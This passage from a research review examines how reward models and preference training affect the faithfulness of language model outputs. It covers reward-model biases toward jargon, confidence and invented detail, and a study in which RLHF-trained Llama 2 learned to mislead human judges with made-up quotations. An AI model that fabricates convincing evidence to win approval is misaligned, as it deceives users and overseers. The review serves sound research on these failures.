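Reward models can also make errors of their own, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured some of them in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to questions so that each exaggerated one feature, such as length or technical jargon, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models and a panel of people then judged the original and exaggerated versions.

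The reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of pairs. The disagreement rate was above 50%, worse than chance, for both jargon and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

Part of the cause was a slight imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The reward models apparently turned this weak pattern into a strong one. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. People and reward models mostly agreed, though, on lists and other structured formats.

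*RewardExplainer* (2026) reports similar biases in another reward model, which favored redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

These weaknesses can be partly fixed. RM-Bench, a widely used test, includes hard pairs in which the worse answer is more elaborate in style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports scores of 42% and 49% on these pairs for two older reward models from Skywork, a Chinese AI company. The four reward models in the 2025 study were trained on the same generation of Skywork's data. A newer Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scores 86.5%, and a version trained on 40 million pairs scores 93.5%.

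Real human choices can also help test for this bias, since people don't always favor the more elaborate answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) assembled 1,000 comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer to one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting.

But a reward model can score well on such tests and still reward fabrication. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, examined the Skywork model that scores 86.5%. They used questions about plausible events that never happened, and had other language models rewrite the answers to add specific, subtly false details. The details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to a 93% chance that the altered answer is preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, chose the altered answer only 16% of the time.

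This is the most direct evidence here that a reward model can favor fabrication. The questions came with no source, so the evidence concerns factuality, and a reward model might do better with a document to check against. The rewriting may also have removed honest doubt from the original answers, in which case some of the gain came from sounding more certain. Wang and colleagues found that the same model often gave higher scores to text with three spaces between words, so some of its preferences have nothing to do with what people find persuasive. They also caution that a language model may never learn to exploit a given bias, because it may rarely produce text that triggers it.

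Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the effect of certainty separately. They took right and wrong answers to questions from four benchmarks and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some of them. All five reward models they tested, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

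That experiment tested only hedges that expressed the writer's own doubt, not hedges that came from a source, like the engineer's "may". If the bias extends to hedges from a source, it would favor summaries that turn a possibility into a fact.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed the activity along it. The corrected models still favored direct answers to questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, but favored hedged answers where they had ranked them incorrectly.

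Fixing one bias can also create another. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models trained on data meant to remove the preference for long answers scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting a reward model for one bias redirects training pressure towards others. A reward model that no longer favors length might still favor confident wording or invented detail, so developers need to test for fabrication directly.

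## What preference training does to faithfulness

To test whether a preference-trained model has picked up the biases of raters and reward models, researchers can compare it with the same model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. Some of the best-known results instead use a model from before SFT as the baseline, which makes preference training look better than it was.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

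In the first large experiment, preference training made summaries more accurate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. Hired raters then chose one summary from each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and optimized the summarizer against it with PPO.

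The raters and the reward model both saw the original post. The researchers also took unusual care with the raters, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and continually checking their judgments. They defined a summary's quality as how faithfully it would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

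Raters then scored summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including accuracy, defined as the degree to which the post contains the summary's statements. This is nearly the definition of faithfulness. The models with preference training scored higher than the SFT models on every quality, including accuracy, but they gained most in coverage of the post's important content. The larger model's summaries got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, up from 20% before preference training.

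One of their examples is a post by a man who is about to cycle to the beach on his first ever date. The SFT model's summary included the beach date with a girl he had met a few days earlier and his question about what to bring. The summary after preference training added that it was his first date, that they would cycle and that he was "a bit nervous and excited". In the post he was "really nervous and excited". The second summary is more informative, but it slightly changes a detail that the first one left out.

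Preference training also made the summaries longer, which explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over SFT in people's choices. Length is less likely to explain the gain in accuracy, since a longer summary has more chances to be wrong. A bigger concern is that the people who scored accuracy belonged to the same workforce as those who made the training choices. If they tended to overlook a certain kind of fabrication, the training would not have discouraged it, and it would not have shown up in the scores. Raters may also have given higher accuracy scores to summaries they liked for other reasons, as Hosking and colleagues found crowdworkers do.

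Tests of the reward model are more reassuring, because they did not depend on anyone's overall impression. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, leaving it fluent but wrong, the larger reward model preferred the original 97% of the time. It also preferred summaries that people had improved with small edits 83% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of raters did (84%). When the edits made a summary shorter, it preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

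These results apply to a moderate amount of optimization. In a separate test with an earlier reward model, the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. As they weakened it further, people liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Training on the same choices can therefore make a model better or worse, depending on how far the training goes.

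### InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied the method to general requests from its customers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company trained GPT-3 on example answers and then on human rankings of the model's outputs to produce InstructGPT. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, such as summarizing a document or answering questions about it, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

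This comparison measures the combined effect of SFT and preference training, since GPT-3 had undergone neither, although people often take it as evidence that preference training reduces fabrication. In the same ratings, the SFT model made things up less often than the models that had gone on to preference training. SFT therefore accounts for the whole improvement, and preference training reversed part of it. The ratings combine models of three sizes and do not control for answer length, so they are weaker evidence of the reversal than a controlled experiment would be.

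Automatic tests on public datasets include all the stages. These are scores for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, when it received no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO | After PPO mixed with original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
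| QuAC, a conversation about a passage (F1) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |

SQuAD 2.0 is the closest of the three to a test of fabrication. Some of its questions can't be answered from the passage, and the model is instructed to reply "Not in background" to those. The score fell by 14 points during PPO. However, all three scores are based on word overlap with a reference answer, so a model that gave the right answer in a more conversational style would also lose points.

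The last column shows a version of PPO that alternated preference training with ordinary next-word prediction on GPT-3's original training text. This recovered most of the drop in scores, and raters liked the outputs about as much as those from PPO alone. Strengthening the penalty for drift worked less well in tests on a smaller model. Even with the penalty at 100 times its usual strength, scores on SQuAD 2.0 and another reading test did not fully recover.

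One plausible explanation for the loss of faithfulness is that the training rarely rewards careful use of a source, which can weaken the skill even if no rater prefers a fabrication. Only 4.2% of the customer requests in the training data asked for a summary and 2.6% asked a question about a given text, while almost half asked the model to write something new.

Factuality improved, however. On TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions without giving them a source, the largest model's share of true answers rose from 52% after SFT to 76% after PPO. The same training can therefore make a model's answers more truthful about the world but less faithful to a source document.

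InstructGPT also shows that raters' instructions matter. The reward models in the previous section favored confident wording, but Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward humility. They suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged too much. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

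### The same choices with a different measure

Choi and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model of about the same size as the larger Reddit summarizer, and compared versions that had learned from the human choices that Stiennon and colleagues released. Instead of asking raters about accuracy, they used AlignScore and FactCC. The table gives scores out of 100 for two decoding rules:

| Training | AlignScore, beam search | AlignScore, greedy | FactCC, beam search | FactCC, greedy |
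|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89.2 | 83.5 | 64.2 | 53.5 |
| SFT on more human-written summaries | 87.3 | 82.3 | 61.5 | 57.1 |
| PPO on human choices | 83.1 | 75.9 | 54.4 | 47.5 |
| DPO on human choices | 88.1 | 82.6 | 61.7 | 54.1 |
| DPO on machine-made pairs | 91.6 | 86.8 | 72.1 | 59.4 |

PPO lowered both metrics under both decoding rules. DPO had a much smaller effect, and one of its four scores rose slightly. Extra SFT lowered AlignScore a little more than DPO did, so a drop of one or two points is not specific to preference training.

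The greedy scores are the safer comparison. With beam search, the SFT model responded to only 81% of posts and the PPO model responded to all of them, so the two averages may cover different posts. With greedy decoding, both models responded to more than 99%, and the gap in AlignScore was 7.7 points. Switching the SFT model from beam search to greedy decoding alone lowered its score by 5.7 points.

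The difference between the PPO and DPO results is probably weak evidence about the algorithms themselves. Choi and colleagues downloaded someone else's PPO model but ran DPO themselves, with a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.5), so the PPO model may simply have drifted further.

The PPO result seems to contradict Stiennon and colleagues, who also used PPO on the same kind of posts but found that accuracy rose. There are at least three possible explanations. The downloaded model may have been worse than theirs, perhaps because its developers optimized too hard. The raters may have missed fabrications that AlignScore detects. Or the PPO summaries may have been no less faithful but copied less from the posts, which lowers AlignScore. People could test these explanations by comparing each sentence of both models' summaries with the post, but nobody seems to have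 done so.

One pair of summaries shows a real loss of faithfulness. A 19-year-old wrote a post asking what a male friend wanted from her after they had kissed. The DPO model summarized it as "I don't know what the boy wants from me" and added that she did not know what she wanted from him either. The sentence is neat and balanced, but only its first half has support in the post as Choi and colleagues print it. The model trained on machine-made pairs stayed closer to the post, with a clipped, subjectless summary that began "Became really good friends with a guy".

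### Changing only the pairs

That last model shows how much the effect of preference training depends on which outputs it rewards. Choi and colleagues produced the model's training pairs without human raters. For each post, the SFT model wrote one summary with beam search and another by sampling at a temperature so high that the output was nearly random. The researchers labeled the beam-search summary as better and applied DPO.

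They also tried other pairs, keeping the model and algorithm the same. These are the AlignScores with beam search:

| Summary labeled better | Summary labeled worse | AlignScore after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Near-random sample | 91.6 |
| Greedy | Near-random sample | 90.6 |
| Near-random sample | Beam search | 87.6 |
| Beam search | Greedy | 52.0 |

The SFT model scored 89.2, so preferring the more faithful summaries raised the score and preferring the random ones lowered it. This supports the first section's point that DPO has no built-in tendency to fabricate. The model in the last row failed differently. Beam search and greedy decoding often gave almost the same summary, so the model had little to learn from, and its output no longer resembled a summary. A lower faithfulness score after preference training can therefore result from broken output as well as fluent fabrication.

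The gain from machine-made pairs was only 0.4 points with Llama 2 in place of GPT-J. When the procedure was repeated, with each new model writing the next set of preferred summaries, the summaries copied more and more from the posts. In one example, the summary after three rounds was almost the same as the post's title.

People did not clearly prefer the more faithful model overall. As a judge, GPT-3.5 chose the more faithful model's summaries over those of the DPO model trained on human choices 50% of the time with greedy decoding and 47% with beam search. Choi and colleagues suggest that their more faithful model may be less fluent.

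They also report that human judges chose their model's summaries 51% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the model's overall popularity, because they had picked 50 pairs in which their model's summary scored higher on AlignScore and 50 in which the other model's did. Anyone who always chose the higher-scoring summary would have split the choices evenly. The judges' 69% rate of agreement with AlignScore is more useful. They chose the summary it rated as more faithful in 35 of the first 50 pairs and 34 of the second. When one summary was much more faithful by this measure, people usually picked it.

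### An invented age

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also changed the source of the choices, training one summarizer on people's choices between summaries and another on a language model's. People liked the two about equally.

When the researchers read the summaries, they noticed that the model trained on human choices sometimes added plausible details that the other model did not. One of its summaries gave the writer's age as 20, although the post neither mentioned nor implied an age. Reddit users who ask for advice often state their age, so a model could easily learn to add one.

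The other model's summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences, but they weren't always faithful to the source either. Several ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer had not asked anything like that.

The researchers then had people rank summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model had written them. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, but with so few posts, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. The invented age therefore illustrates the problem well but provides almost no evidence of how common it is.

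### Losses from supervised training

Supervised training, like preference training, can make a model less faithful. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-7B, an open model, in two supervised stages. The first used tasks that depend on a given text, such as summarizing news articles and answering questions from web pages. The second used general instructions and example answers.

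The second stage raised the model's score for following open-ended instructions from 0.30 to 0.74. But its average faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers, measured with a version of SummaC, fell from 0.82 to 0.55, even though the test instructions explicitly told it not to include information from outside the passages. Faithfulness fell much less on questions whose answers were short phrases copied from a passage.

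The model's answers also became longer, which could have lowered the scores. The researchers therefore looked separately at outputs no longer than the reference answer and at outputs more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness dropped substantially in both groups, though more in the longer one, so length explains only part of the loss.

A change in copying may explain some of the remaining drop in SummaC scores. Stiennon and colleagues found that models trained to summarize the same collection of news articles copied extensively from them. If the first stage trained LLaMA to copy and the second trained it to use its own words, SummaC scores would fall even for accurate paraphrases. Overlap with reference answers fell only from 0.34 to 0.32, which fits this explanation better than a large loss of accuracy.

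The researchers had removed all examples with a source text from the second stage. As with InstructGPT, the model may have lost a skill that the new training did not exercise. In the reverse experiment, Wu and colleagues trained Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, on tasks with a source. It became more faithful, but its score for following instructions fell by 38%.

Human preferences can influence supervised training indirectly, through the example answers. Some of these answers came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences. From another collection, the researchers kept only examples that people had rated well. A model can therefore pick up the style of a preference-trained model by imitation, and comparing the model before and after its own preference training would miss this influence.

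### Reasoning models

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how training models to reason affects their factual accuracy. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* reports that four models trained with SFT followed by reinforcement learning answered factual questions more accurately than their counterparts without reasoning training. Models that had received only one of the two stages did worse than their counterparts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* compared six reasoning models with ordinary ones and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more.

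The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Four of those six had learned to reason by imitating the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, through SFT without reinforcement learning. The first paper also found that such models did worse.

These results are about factuality, and the training rewarded reasoning rather than human preferences. They are relevant mainly for showing that the combination of training stages can matter more than any single stage. The faithfulness experiments above used GPT-3, GPT-J and the first two generations of Llama, which are far weaker than today's models, so they can show how preference training goes wrong but not how large the effect is in a current product.

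### Convincing answers that are wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave Llama 2 a long passage and a question about it with two possible answers, and asked it to pick one and argue for it. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could read the passage, and they earned a bonus if they chose correctly.

The researchers trained the model with PPO against two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. Neither kind of training made the model noticeably more accurate, but people approved of its answers more often, by 6 and 9 percentage points. The effect was largest on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

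| Reward model | Wrong answers that people approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| General preferences | 47% | 70% |

People spent the full three minutes in both cases, so they were not making less effort. After training with the first reward model, their judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The model had invented evidence before preference training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and its inventions after training were more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues therefore show that fabrications became harder to spot, but not that they became more common.

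The result is consistent with the rater studies in the previous section, where people who could not easily check a text favored confident wording. But the result depends on how much information the reward model received during training, and a later re-examination found that it received very little.

### What the reward model could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to build on the experiment. When the researchers ran the experiment's code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

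Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut the input to fewer than 500. In 86% to 89% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage did not contain enough to settle the question. Both reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without any of the passage.

The mathematics of RLHF shows why this matters. For the goal in the first section, the best solution is

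$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and *r* is the reward. If the reward model cannot see the source *x*, then *r* depends only on the output, and the source can affect the result only through the starting model.

Suppose the starting model, given the notice about the Mill Street bridge, is ten times as likely to write a faithful sentence as the one with the invented floods. A reward model without access to the notice scores the smoother, invented sentence half a point higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of the invented sentence relative to the faithful one by about 148, so the trained model is about 15 times as likely to write the invented sentence.

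In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the starting model usually also lacked the relevant part of the passage, so neither factor in the formula could reliably favor the right answer. The only way to increase the reward was to argue more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, this time giving the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with the original experiment, where it stayed at around 50%.

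They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle longer inputs, and had the model reason before it answered. In their instructions to the reward model, they described a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified and said not to trust unverified ones, which directly discourages fabrication. When they kept these changes but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so seeing the passage was essential to the improvement.

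That test also complicates their explanation of the original result. In their rerun of the original code, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. With the newer model and instructions, accuracy no longer fell even though the passages were missing, so the missing passages alone don't explain the fall. This doesn't show that the persuasion effect disappeared, because a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate.

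The re-examination has other limits. Chandna and colleagues retrained the model with only one of the two reward models. They also did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows whether people would still approve more wrong answers from the corrected model. Wen and colleagues also found a similar effect for computer programs, with people's approval of wrong programs rising from 30% to 48%. In that experiment, their code cut off about a third of the task descriptions. This problem was milder, and Chandna and colleagues think it probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

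Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion. In a reply in the longer version of the re-examination, they say that they deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate flawed supervision, and that they neither instructed the model to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They consider a reward model without the passage realistic because people with limited time can't check long documents. They add that common training software also shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may do the same.

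The reply is persuasive about the reward model but less so about the model in training. Real raters often judge text without checking its source, and it is useful to know what happens when they do. But a developer who wants a faithful summarizer has no reason to hide most of the document from it. The original paper also presented its method as standard practice and did not mention that either model lacked the passage. Its results are best read as evidence about training in which nobody checks the source, not about preference training in general.

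### Access to the source and time to use it

The comparisons look more consistent when sorted by what the reward model, or the people whose choices trained it, could see:

| Experiment | Source visible? | Change during preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, PPO | Yes | Rated accuracy rose |
| Ouyang and colleagues, PPO | Yes | More invented content than after SFT |
| Choi and colleagues, PPO | Yes | AlignScore fell by 6 to 8 points |
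| Choi and colleagues, DPO | Yes | AlignScore fell by about 1 point |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | No | Wrong answers became more convincing, with no gain in accuracy |
| Chandna and colleagues, PPO | Yes | Correct answers rose from 49% to 72% |

Three of the five experiments with a visible source still found a slight to moderate loss of faithfulness, so a visible source does not guarantee an improvement. Neglect of tasks with a source, excessive optimization, or a metric that favors copying could each explain part of these losses. Without the source, training had no reliable way to distinguish a true argument from an invented one.

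Access to the source also helps little if raters don't have time to read it. The human judges in the study by Wen and colleagues had the passage but only three minutes, and most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. A typical Reddit post takes a minute or two. Someone who rates summaries of long reports at a normal pace, even with the report open in another window, may be closer to the judge who never saw the source than to the rater who read the whole post.

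## Training that rewards faithfulness directly

Choi and colleagues raised or lowered AlignScores by changing only which summaries DPO rewarded. Other experiments choose which outputs to reward by judging the outputs, instead of using Choi and colleagues' simple decoding rule. Rewarding faithfulness can work even when the absence of such a reward didn't cause the original loss of faithfulness, so its success doesn't reveal the cause.

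### Changing only the feedback

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) compared four kinds of feedback in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. They had thirteen models summarize news articles, medical papers, meetings and other documents, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with DPO four times, each time on 92,000 pairs of summaries. The training runs differed only in the feedback that determined which summary in each pair was better.

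Human annotators checked each resulting model's summaries of 70 documents. Faithfulness is the share of a summary's sentences that the source supports. Completeness is the share of the document's key facts that the summary includes, and conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

| Feedback | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
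| One overall score from a small model | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| One overall score from a large model | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| Three separate scores from the large model | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| Sentence and key-fact checks by the large model | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

Training on the small model's overall scores made summaries more complete and concise but less faithful, while training on the detailed checks improved all three qualities. In an automatic evaluation of 1,400 documents, the small model's feedback also produced the least faithful summaries and the detailed checks produced the most faithful. Song and colleagues did not measure fluency because they considered language models already fluent enough.

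Models trained on overall scores may have learned style. Under the three coarser kinds of feedback, modern language models wrote 89% to 95% of the winning summaries, while older summarizers such as BART wrote most of the losing ones. A model trained on such pairs can learn to sound like a modern language model without learning to check its source. Under the detailed checks, older systems wrote 19% of the winning summaries.

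Faithfulness depended on the training algorithm as well as the feedback. When Song and colleagues used the same detailed checks with PPO, the automatic faithfulness score fell from 86.4% to 84.2%, whereas DPO had raised it to 93.1%. They suspect that PPO's reward model, which was also small, failed to learn the scores properly. A third method, KTO, which learns from single outputs labeled good or bad, greatly improved conciseness but lowered faithfulness to 80.9%.

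### Correcting mislabeled pairs

Developers who already have a large set of preference pairs can try to repair it. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called F-DPO. In the paper's example, a question asks for the capital of Australia, and raters may prefer a confident answer that names Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra". Ordinary DPO would then make the Sydney answer more likely.

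F-DPO starts by giving every answer a label *h*, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a fabrication. For a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the difference is

$$\Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

If $\Delta h = -1$, the chosen answer is fabricated and the rejected one is factual, so F-DPO swaps them and "Canberra" becomes the chosen answer. If both answers are factual or both are fabricated, F-DPO doesn't swap them.

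The method then adds a margin $\lambda$ to pairs in which the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is fabricated, including those it has just swapped. With *m* for the difference between the two logarithms in the ordinary DPO loss, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big]$$

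Without the margin, a pair has less influence on the model as the model learns it. With $\beta = 0.1$, its influence starts at half the maximum and drops to about 5% when *m* reaches 30. With $\lambda = 100$, the value Chaduvula and colleagues recommend, its influence is still above 99% at that point. Pairs that differ in factuality therefore dominate the training, and the usual restraint on drifting from the starting model hardly applies to them.

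The training data were 45,000 pairs, drawn from Skywork's preference collection and from correct answers that a language model had rewritten to include errors. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and also scored the trained models' answers. The table gives the share of answers it scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, on held-out questions from the same data and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general requests:

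| Model | Held-out, before | Held-out, DPO | Held-out, F-DPO | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
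| Gemma 2 (9B) | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the held-out questions, ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, and F-DPO did better than DPO on all seven. Swapping the mislabeled pairs, without a margin, lowered the fabrication rate for all five models tested this way, including from 23.8% to 17.6% for Qwen2. Only the labels changed in that comparison, so it is good evidence that mislabeled pairs caused some of the fabrication.

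The margin alone cut Qwen3's rate from 30.2% to 15.0%, while the swaps alone cut it only to 28.0%. In the formula, $\Delta h$ is −1 for an unswapped, mislabeled pair, so the margin reduces the pair's influence almost to zero. This may explain the difference, since using the margin alone is close to deleting the bad pairs and emphasizing the good ones.

Qwen3's fivefold improvement did not carry over to AlpacaEval, where its rate rose slightly. Part of the held-out gain may not reflect better factual accuracy, because a model could also raise its factuality scores by refusing harmful requests more often. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini rated an answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because the answer complied with a request for help breaking into encrypted communications, and rated a refusal 9.

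On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which are scored without GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. People checked only a sample of GPT-4o-mini's factuality judgments, and their own judgments had a correlation of 0.8 with them. GPT-4o-mini also rated helpfulness, which improved for all seven models on the held-out questions and changed little on AlpacaEval. Nobody measured fluency or human preference. The labels and scores also involved no source document, so the F-DPO results are mainly evidence about factuality rather than faithfulness.

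### Pairs from metrics and planted errors

For summaries, a simple approach is to use a faithfulness metric as the reward, as *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) did with an entailment model. That model classified only 60% of the BBC reference summaries as following from their articles. Ye and colleagues found in early trials that training directly on metric scores often made models lose abilities they already had, unless both the model and the metric were large.

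They therefore used the metrics only to choose between summaries. Their model wrote two similar summaries of each document, for example the best and second-best results of beam search. SummaC-Conv and a measure of sentence similarity scored both, and the researchers kept the pair only if the two metrics agreed on the winner. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. They then applied DPO and tested the models with AlignScore, which they had not used in training. These are the scores on Reddit posts:

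| Model | Before | After training on human choices | After training on metric-chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 89.1 | not tested | 90.9 |

All the models trained on human labels scored lower afterward, while those trained on the metrics' labels scored higher. The training algorithms also differed, because the models in the middle column learned from a reward model. A cleaner comparison used BART on BBC articles, with pairs of summaries generated by beam search and greedy decoding. Always labeling the beam-search summary as better, as Choi and colleagues did, gave an AlignScore of 36.3. Labeling the pairs with the two metrics instead gave 79.9, and dropping the pairs on which the metrics disagreed raised the score to 86.1.

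No human raters checked these summaries. FactCC scores also rose for all four models on both datasets, but FactCC, AlignScore and SummaC-Conv all rely on entailment models, so they may make the same mistakes.

*TrueBrief* describes a method from JPMorgan that makes pairs of chosen and rejected summaries by planting errors in good ones. A program replaces names, dates and numbers with false ones, and a language model then paraphrases some sentences and adds unsupported details. For the bridge notice, the rejected summary might read just like the chosen one but give the date as "June" and mention winter floods. Since both versions are fluent, a model trained on the pair has little to learn from it except faithfulness.

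The number of planted errors affected the faithfulness score. For the smallest model, combining false names and numbers with light paraphrasing raised the score to 0.77, from 0.73 with no planted errors. With heavy paraphrasing instead, the score was 0.71, possibly because the rejected summaries then also differed in style.

| Qwen2.5 model | Faithfulness, SFT | Faithfulness, DPO | Completeness, SFT | Completeness, DPO | Fluency, SFT | Fluency, DPO |
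|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.54 | 2.66 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.15 | 3.20 | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| 3B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.52 | 3.43 | 4.72 | 4.71 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.79 | 3.80 | 4.83 | 4.85 |

Fluency did not drop at any model size, but the two larger models showed no gain in faithfulness. Even the largest gain, 0.04, was no bigger than the reported standard deviation. GPT-4o assigned all these scores, and no people rated the trained models' summaries. The researchers did check GPT-4o's faithfulness scoring against human annotations from another dataset, where its scores averaged 0.97 for summaries without fabrications and 0.81 for those with them.

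### Discharge instructions rated by clinicians

Human evidence is stronger for a medical task. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 (8B) turn doctors' accounts of hospital stays into instructions for patients going home. An automatic detector flagged unsupported medical content and the model revised it, repeating the cycle until the detector found nothing or they reached a limit. The researchers then applied DPO, with the revised version as the chosen output and the original as the rejected one.

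Clinicians who did not know which system had written a text counted the errors and rated its quality from 1 to 5:

| Method | Errors | Consistency with source | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 29 | 4.08 | 4.05 | 3.83 | 3.23 |
| SFT on clinicians' instructions | 57 | 3.03 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 3.03 |
| Revision with a detector, no training | 22 | 4.13 | 4.53 | 4.48 | 3.95 |
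| DPO on revised pairs | 15 | 4.40 | 4.05 | 4.28 | 3.90 |

Supervised training, with no preference training, produced the most fluent text but almost doubled the errors. The clinicians' instructions, like the BBC introductions, probably contained true details that were missing from the source. DPO on the revised pairs halved the errors without changing fluency.

All of the improvement came from a drop in unsupported additions, from 21 to 7. Statements that contradicted the source stayed at 8. Leaving out a dubious medication is easier than reporting a medication accurately, and a method that teaches a model to delete will mainly reduce additions.

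The test was small. Every average is a multiple of 0.025, as it would be with two raters and about 20 texts per system. The table shows the best version of each method, which favors the new methods. Errors fell from 26 to 13 in one smaller model and from 15 to 13 in another, but a single clinician counted them, and a language model rated quality.

### Rewarding accuracy and naturalness together

The Dutch literary translation system in *Multi-perspective Alignment for Increasing Naturalness in Neural Machine Translation* learned from 495 English books and their translations. Lai and colleagues then rewarded it with COMET for accuracy and with a classifier that estimated whether a person or a machine had translated a sentence. The reward was the harmonic mean of the two scores:

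$$r = \frac{2}{1/r_{\text{natural}} + 1/r_{\text{accurate}}}$$

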